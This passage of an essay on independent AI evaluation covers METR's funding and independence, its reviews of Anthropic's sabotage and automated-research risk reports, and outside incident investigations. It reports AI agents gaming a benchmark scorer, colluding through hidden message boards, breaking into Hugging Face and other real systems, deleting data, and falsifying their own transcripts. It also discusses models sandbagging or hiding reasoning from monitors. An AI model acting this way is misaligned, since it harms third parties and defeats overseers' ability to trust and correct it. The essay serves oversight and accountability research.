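Readers also can't tell from a general disclosure whether anyone on a particular team has a close relationship with someone at the developer. METR could state this for each assessment without naming anyone. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost little compared with $71 million and would answer much of the criticism.

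Gyges's argument about money depends on a longer chain of connections. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded, and several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving.

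Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admits having no proof. Even if that is true, $10 million is a small share of what METR has raised, and METR could afford to lose it. Nothing in the funding chain shows that anyone at Anthropic can influence METR's budget. The more convincing worry is that a few funders with similar views support much of the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the funding behind outside evaluations was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Funders can have an effect without asking for particular findings, by choosing which questions and organisations to support.

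Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. But an evaluator doesn't need to match a company's headcount. About two and a half full-time staff were enough for METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. Still, one small team can investigate only a few questions at a time, and METR also works with OpenAI and other developers. Gyges's criticism is right if embedding METR is supposed to mean that someone is watching all of Anthropic's safety work.

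Gyges considers the last premise, that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, the least important. The contract Anthropic announced a month after the essay makes METR's position somewhat more secure. But Gyges asked for an auditor with enforceable oversight powers "beyond publication rights", and METR still does not have such powers.

The essay therefore makes a good case against comparing METR to a bank regulator. METR itself said years earlier that its informal pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie", since the essay's evidence is about METR's position, not Amodei's intentions. The essay also doesn't show that any of METR's published findings were wrong.

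### The open letter's conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories ask frontier AI companies to meet at least five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, has other significant commercial business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
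2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can go directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
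4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue after unflattering findings.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

Accenture does not meet the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. The condition allows a developer to pay an evaluator directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This seems too lenient, because a developer can pay the same fee whatever the evaluator finds and then decide not to renew the contract. The signatories partly address this in the fourth condition, which calls for funding that would continue after unfavorable findings, but they don't say where the money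 should come from.

The third condition is ambiguous, which matters for anyone who copies its wording into a contract. The signatories would allow a "time-limited redaction process", which could mean that the developer has a deadline for requesting redactions or that the redactions expire. The exception for intellectual property might also have allowed many of Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment.

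The signatories all acted in a personal capacity. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who do not work for an evaluator, and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms. The conditions therefore deserve scrutiny, but most of them also serve readers, who need to know whether a developer shaped the findings.

The letter cites a set of terms called AEF-1 as an example. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, the early adopters of AEF-1 are Transluce, in a mental health evaluation; METR, in its Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, in its published principles. Adopting AEF-1 does not guarantee that an evaluation meets all five of the letter's conditions. In METR's pilot, for example, a company could withdraw without the public finding out. The terms of any evaluation that cites the standard are therefore worth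 checking.

### Retaliation and the fear of it

A developer can retaliate against an embedded evaluator by ending its access or not inviting it back. Researchers without an agreement usually need an account to study a model, and the company can suspend it. Research into safeguards can also look like misuse, since both involve trying to get harmful answers. Some contracts forbid testing altogether. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes an AI startup that offered a law school a licence for its new product on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it.

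In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical "safe harbor" for independent evaluators in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. To stop people from using research as an excuse for misuse, developers could let universities or other trusted organisations vet applicants, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions.

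The idea of protecting outside research drew on computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) later supported such protection, after a review of seven major companies' policies, access terms and enforcement. Many speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal and technical safe harbours, more standardised procedures and shared terminology.

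The open letter asks that embedded evaluators also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. But a promise not to sue would not help much if the developer could simply end their access by taking back the laptops. An agreement could let the developer end the evaluation early, but require it to give notice and written reasons first, and allow the evaluator to publish those reasons and its findings so far.

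Retaliation can also affect employees who talk to evaluators. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

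The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without seeing the messages and knowing how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Whatever led to the firings, other employees now have reason to worry about what they say to METR. An evaluator that depends on candid conversations may therefore learn less, and would have trouble noticing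 what employees had stopped telling it.

Clear rules would reduce this problem. Before an evaluation starts, the developer could tell staff in writing which subjects they can discuss freely and which need permission, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Anthropic encouraged staff to treat METR's team like colleagues, which is a start, but an employee might want a more definite assurance before describing a manager's mistake. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but that protection doesn't extend to reports made to a private evaluator like METR.

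### Who should pay

The four main ways to fund outside evaluation give developers different amounts of power over the evaluator.

| Funding | What the developer can do after an unwelcome finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment, as with Accenture | Decline to renew the contract | The evaluator's income depends on the company it judges |
| Donations, as with METR | Withhold access or free tokens, but not the evaluator's main income | A few donors can shape the field, and some may have a stake in a developer |
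| A pooled levy on developers | Very little, if an independent manager chooses the evaluators | Developers may try to control the fund |
| Government money | Lobby for a smaller budget | Political priorities can change |

Direct payment is common in other industries, including financial auditing, and can provide a lot of money quickly. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. If it does, it will also need limits on evaluators' other business, like those auditors face, and a public regulator to inspect evaluators' work. Embedded evaluation at frontier developers does not have either of these yet.

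Donations have let METR criticise developers without worrying about fees. But they are a poor basis for a permanent system, because donors can lose interest and are not obliged to ensure that every developer gets an evaluator.

With a pooled levy, each developer would pay into a fund whether or not it liked the findings, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. Having the fund choose matters more than pooling the money, because if developers still chose the evaluators, the evaluators would have almost as much reason to please them as they do now.

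A plan for such a fund in Tech Policy Press cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran it. Independent management would also reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The fund would have to define who counts as an independent assessor, for example by requiring good security and a record of testing models. The plan also calls for rules for the whole profession and for checks like the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to approve important decisions.

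Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that their second level of audit would cost at least $1 million, so auditing eight developers once a year would cost at least $8 million. Even ten times that amount would be less than half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in an average year of the Accenture plan. Developers could set up a modest fund well before they agree on an industry body to write and enforce standards.

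With government funding, evaluators would not have to rely on developers for money. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favours more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming because it thinks there may be too few evaluators, and that they may lack resources and independence. It suggests paying for research, computing power and training, and helping evaluators get access to systems. It also wants the government to be able to run its own evaluations in case independent auditors do not provide enough assurance.

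A government has its own interests, however, which may include helping its country's companies win a race with foreign rivals or using the same models in its military. An evaluator that relied on one agency could have its budget cut after an election, even if its work was good. METR's mix of private donors, a British government institute and a small European contract is safer, because no single funder could easily close METR down. But none of these funders can make a developer give METR access to its models.

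## Reviewing a developer's own risk claims

An evaluator with good funding and careful terms still has to check whether a developer's claims are true. In a document review, the evaluator looks for places where the developer's own argument that its models are safe enough could fail.

### How a review works

The reviewer first lists the argument's claims to show which ones the conclusion depends on. Developers sometimes do part of this themselves. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do something harmful without leaving signs of it.

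Claim 1 deserves most of a reviewer's time. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, according to Anthropic, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now but has doubts about the evidence, which comes largely from tests in which the models were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. This evidence is partly circular, because a model that was good at hiding things might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose.

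A reviewer also has to look for what a developer's claims leave out. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight dangers Anthropic had thought of gives little assurance about the ones it hadn't, and he finds it odd that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

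Next, the reviewer lists the evidence for each claim and records how far they could check it. They may have rerun a test or read the raw transcripts for some of the evidence, but had only a summary or the developer's word for the rest. A review that does not separate these cases makes the developer's assurances look like the reviewer's findings.

The reviewer can ask for evidence that should exist but isn't in the developer's report. For example, if a developer says it has found no worrying incidents, the reviewer needs to know how hard it looked.

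In the last step, METR rates whether the reasoning supports each main claim and whether the developer has presented enough information, then says whether it agrees with the claim. It can therefore agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR calls a problem minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it is likely to overturn the conclusion.

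### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging something in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or planting flaws in code.

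Three general claims about Opus 4 supported the argument: it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks even when told to, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

Besides the unredacted report, Anthropic gave METR a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

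METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR would otherwise have to make, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one and explain why. For example, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, whether the chain of thought METR could see was the original text or a summary, and whether earlier versions of the model had ever deliberately underperformed in a test. METR cannot publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to make them available to Anthropic's employees, who might notice if one was wrong.

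METR also wanted to ask employees the same questions without showing them the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is far too few to rule out a misleading answer, but the check takes little effort, and other evaluators could repeat it with more employees.

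METR's follow-up questions covered five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it;
- how Anthropic estimated the growth in "effective compute" between models, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms;
- whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought;
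- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

The question about training pressure led to the most important correction. Anthropic had indicated in its checklist answers that the pressure was negligible, and did not know this was a mistake until METR asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

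METR's main disagreement with Anthropic also involved training pressure. METR thought Opus 4 could have been doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought. Anthropic had penalised the model when it was caught cheating on training tasks, and METR thought this could have taught it to cheat only where it would not be caught and not to disclose the cheating.

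METR could not directly verify the effective compute estimates. It also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of transcripts of bad behaviour, but decided against it after concluding with Anthropic's researchers that the behaviours were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect.

METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways, and agreed that the model was unreliable on complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning and lacked stable dangerous goals. Overall, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The final version listed 9 minor issues and 3 significant ones, a few of them new. The total fell mainly because Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues.

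### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 changed while METR was reviewing it. METR therefore published separate reviews of the February 11 version and the March 3 version, which it expected the public text to resemble. It told readers to use the February review. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because reviewing only the corrected report would hide how much needed correcting.

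Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages. METR (2026) also drew on its own evidence, including preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could have been more that nobody had found. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR said it was confident in this partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

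Those weeks of use are good evidence that the model doesn't fail in obvious ways, but weaker evidence that it doesn't commit sabotage, which works best when nobody notices it.

### Automated research in the February 2026 report

METR's next review, in May 2026, was its most critical. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its reasoning was that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research.

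The first step depended mainly on the survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A survey like this cannot show that a risk is very low, because an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand.

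Eleven of the 16 employees chose "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

The follow-ups could also have biased the result. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic selectively contacted employees whose answers implied more risk, and that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and they gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong. The survey's wording also favored reassuring answers. Its title named the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule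 out, and the main question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately even if the survey were neutral. In a trial METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

The rest of the argument also had gaps. Ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI could still greatly speed up research, for example if it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but lacked the expertise to investigate it in depth.

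METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It still agreed, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

METR agreed with Anthropic, and the company seems to have been right about the model, but the more useful finding is that its evidence at the time could not show this. Anthropic published its report in February, before those months of public use. The same survey might give the same reassuring result for a more capable model that really was dangerous.

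METR again published two reviews. In the updated one, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, and so dropped one significant issue and one minor one. The correction only made the description of the survey more accurate. For the next survey, METR recommended more participants, more neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient the company's algorithms were becoming.

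### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, with very different access for each. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument made sense and see what the public version left out, but they had few ways to check the facts independently.

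For the section on automated research, METR could draw on the interviews and internal data from its assessment of research acceleration. METR found that catastrophic risk was low as of July 15 and that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is high.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test for that threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The test requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

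Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, but concludes from the public one that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in the filing for its share sale in early November, saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's figure of roughly two does not settle the question, because it applies to well-specified tasks while the policy refers to overall progress. METR's baseline period may also differ from the policy's, and its estimate was for October, three months after the date the risk report covers. "Plausible" therefore seems a fair word for July, and the case was probably stronger by autumn.

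Anthropic also reworded the threshold shortly before the August report. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A reviewer can guard against this by applying both the old and new definitions and reporting both results.

The new report did address one of METR's criticisms from May. Anthropic had earlier relied on ruling out full automation of its research, but now estimated how much AI was speeding that research up. This change may or may not have been a response to METR's review.

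Anthropic has since accepted METR's broader findings on acceleration. Answering questions from a British parliamentary committee on December 4, its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with the conclusions and accepted that its redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). But Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. A developer is more believable when it agrees with a worrying verdict than with a flattering one, but the committee still cannot check Anthropic's claims or METR's.

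The August report also covered "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. In March and May, METR's confidence had rested partly on how Opus 4.6 behaved after its public release. There will be no such evidence for a model that is never released, so a reviewer will need the company's internal incident records instead.

### What turns access into evidence

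In September 2026, after leading developers had promised to let outsiders into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discussed how to make sure this access produced useful results. The title fairly summarizes the problem with the employee survey. METR had the questions, a breakdown of the answers and an account of the follow-ups, but it could establish mainly that the survey proved very little.

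A finding is valid evidence for a claim only if the test bears on that claim. Stanford HAI recommends asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In its example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad does not show that a model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and other abilities that the problems don't test.

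Anthropic's survey was used to support a claim about what Opus 4.6 could do, but it measured what 16 employees believed the model could do. The argument lacked evidence that employees are good at judging this. METR's decision not to run its transcripts through Anthropic's monitors is a better example of the same reasoning, because doing so could have produced an accuracy figure, but for the wrong kinds of behaviour.

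The measurement also has to be repeatable. Another team following the same procedure should get roughly the same answer, and the developer should not be able to change the procedure after seeing the results. Anthropic's survey failed this requirement too. A team counting the original answers would have reported that 11 of 16 employees thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. Anthropic followed up only on the unwelcome answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met it. Following up with everyone, or with a random selection, would have made the result more convincing, whatever it was.

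In her September essay, Cotra worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned in training to do well on those benchmarks.

This is a strong objection to treating a review as a certificate, but a weaker one to doing reviews at all, since METR's reviews have helped make the claims more precise. In 2025, for example, METR complained that Anthropic had made a claim about hiding reasoning on "complex" tasks without specifying how complex. It suggested stating the length of task that a model could not complete while hiding its reasoning, which an evaluator could test.

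### How much assurance the reviews provide

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a scale for reviewing a developer's risk claims, with four levels of audit described by Brundage and colleagues. The lower two matter most here. Auditors take most of the company's statements on trust at the first level and can catch selective reporting at the second.

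METR's reviews fit the scale only loosely, because the levels describe audits of a developer's wider safety practices and METR usually reviewed one section of one report. The reviews fall roughly as follows, based on time and access.

| Review | Time and private evidence | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Ten weeks; internal documents, a checklist and one structured interview | First, with some features of the second |
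| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | About a month; the unredacted report and written answers | First |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Nine weeks; a supplementary document and correspondence | First |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report alone | First at most |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access; about 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Second, but for one subject |

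The lower placings seem fair even though METR caught selective reporting in the May review, because it relied on documents that Anthropic chose to provide. If Anthropic had left the follow-ups out of its account, METR might not have known to ask about them. In November, METR could compare the report's claims with internal data and with what researchers told it, although Anthropic could still decline its requests.

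None of the reviews reaches the third level, which requires years of continuous oversight. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could move toward that level if it stays long enough and can choose its own subjects.

The scale also does not show who decided that a review should happen. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time. Management would find it harder to narrow or cancel a review requested by the trust.

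### A checklist for readers

1. Which version and which sections did the reviewer read, and which models and dates do they cover?
2. Which claim would do the most damage to the conclusion if it were false, and how good is the evidence for it?
3. What did the reviewer check, what did it see only in summary, and what did it take on trust?
4. What did the reviewer ask for and not get?
5. Does the reviewer accept the developer's argument, or only its conclusion?
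6. Would the verdict be the same without evidence that appeared after the developer made its decision?
7. Did the tests measure the thing the developer claimed, and could another team repeat them?
8. Has the developer changed a threshold or a definition since its last report?
9. What did the developer correct, and can readers still see what the reviewer thought of the original?
10. Could the developer have blocked the review or changed its wording?

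## Investigating an incident from outside

After an AI agent has done real damage, there may be no reliable account of what happened, and some of the evidence may already be gone. A reviewer of a risk report, by contrast, starts with the developer's finished text.

A developer can destroy evidence by fixing a problem. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal software repository that had a security flaw. On July 6, 2026, OpenAI dealt with the flaw by switching to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. The repair was sensible, but within a week OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

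Agents may also alter the records. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

The developer also has more to lose than in a planned test, because it may face lawsuits and official inquiries. Its lawyers will worry about what its staff write down or tell an investigator.

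Evaluators usually run planned tests to find out whether a model would do something harmful. After an incident, investigators already know that it did and have to find out why. An agent that attacked a real company because it misread its instructions needs a different remedy from one that understood them and attacked anyway. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

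*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, proposes a way to tell these cases apart. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the model's environment to see which explanation predicts its behaviour. Nobody can check the model's true motive directly, so the researchers rely on agreement between several independent experiments.

Public reports seldom contain enough information for outsiders to investigate an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reporting is inadequate for AI agents because it relies largely on public data and misses material such as the agent's reasoning.

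### METR's proposal

On July 28, 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed a procedure for investigating such incidents. Developers would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* noted that METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or making up results.

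The table roughly matches METR's main questions with the access they require, and with what METR got when it investigated OpenAI the following month.

| Question | Access required | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, with which models, instructions and safeguards? | Complete transcripts and logs; interviews with staff | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages and conversations with nine researchers; safeguards out of scope |
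| How did the agents reason, and did they deceive people or collude? | Raw chain of thought; the ability to run the models in similar situations | Raw chain of thought, but no way to run the main model |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the models in new situations | Out of scope |
| Did training cause the behaviour? | Automated searches of the training data | Out of scope |
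| Would the planned fixes remove the cause? | The plans, and evidence about the cause | Out of scope |

Running the model matters because a transcript records only the one path the agent took. An investigator can change one detail and run the model again to test whether that detail made a difference. Searching the training data could show how often similar incidents happened during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

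A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that narrower investigations may come first to give the public and others affected the basic facts sooner. An early report needs to state which questions it leaves open, or readers may mistake it for the full investigation.

### What METR did at OpenAI

The break-in grew out of a test that OpenAI began on July 7, when it started launching tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent must hack a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other, which OpenAI had not intended, and began working together. By July 11, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

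METR and OpenAI agreed terms on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, would answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. Six were close to questions METR had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This gave OpenAI a chance to shift some of the blame to the benchmark's designers, but the question was reasonable because the benchmark's impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating.

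The agreed period left out two related episodes. OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and after July 13 they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned fixes. The team used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI.

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's premises. The team began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found transcripts for only three of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts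 covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days on site in total, and supplied 1,196 transcripts it had selected with a simpler and broader search. The investigators repeated their check on the combined set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages. They estimated they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Other evaluators could use the same method whenever a developer chooses the records they see.

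The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators discovered only on the third that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, and the falsifications all appeared to be small tests.

### How many agents took part, and why

METR's figure of roughly 1,200 communicating agents appears to come from OpenAI's broader search for transcripts that mentioned the message board. The search found 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A search like this could also pick up an agent that read messages without writing any.

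The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed login credentials. The total therefore includes agents that never got into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could check only a small part of the model's work by hand, and found a similar automated search had missed some of the falsified transcripts. The figure is reliable enough to show that participation was widespread, but it is not an exact count.

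METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts had described. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

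The evidence for this motive comes largely from what the agents wrote. METR had an AI system analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Because the two motives overlapped so much, METR's conclusion mainly corrects the emphasis of the earlier accounts.

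METR found stronger evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some raised ethical doubts, but they rarely stopped as a result. One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### What METR could not establish

The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not test whether the agents would still attack under different circumstances. It also could not explain why many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

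Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving malicious code an innocent description. METR caught no deliberate lies by the model, but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

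OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions without the report noting it.

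### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and in September it disclosed a fourth. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised the accounts were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of them to reach a security company's database. Anthropic's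 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that UK AISI reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 incident. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, so the outside inquiry helped before it produced any findings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other incidents as serious.

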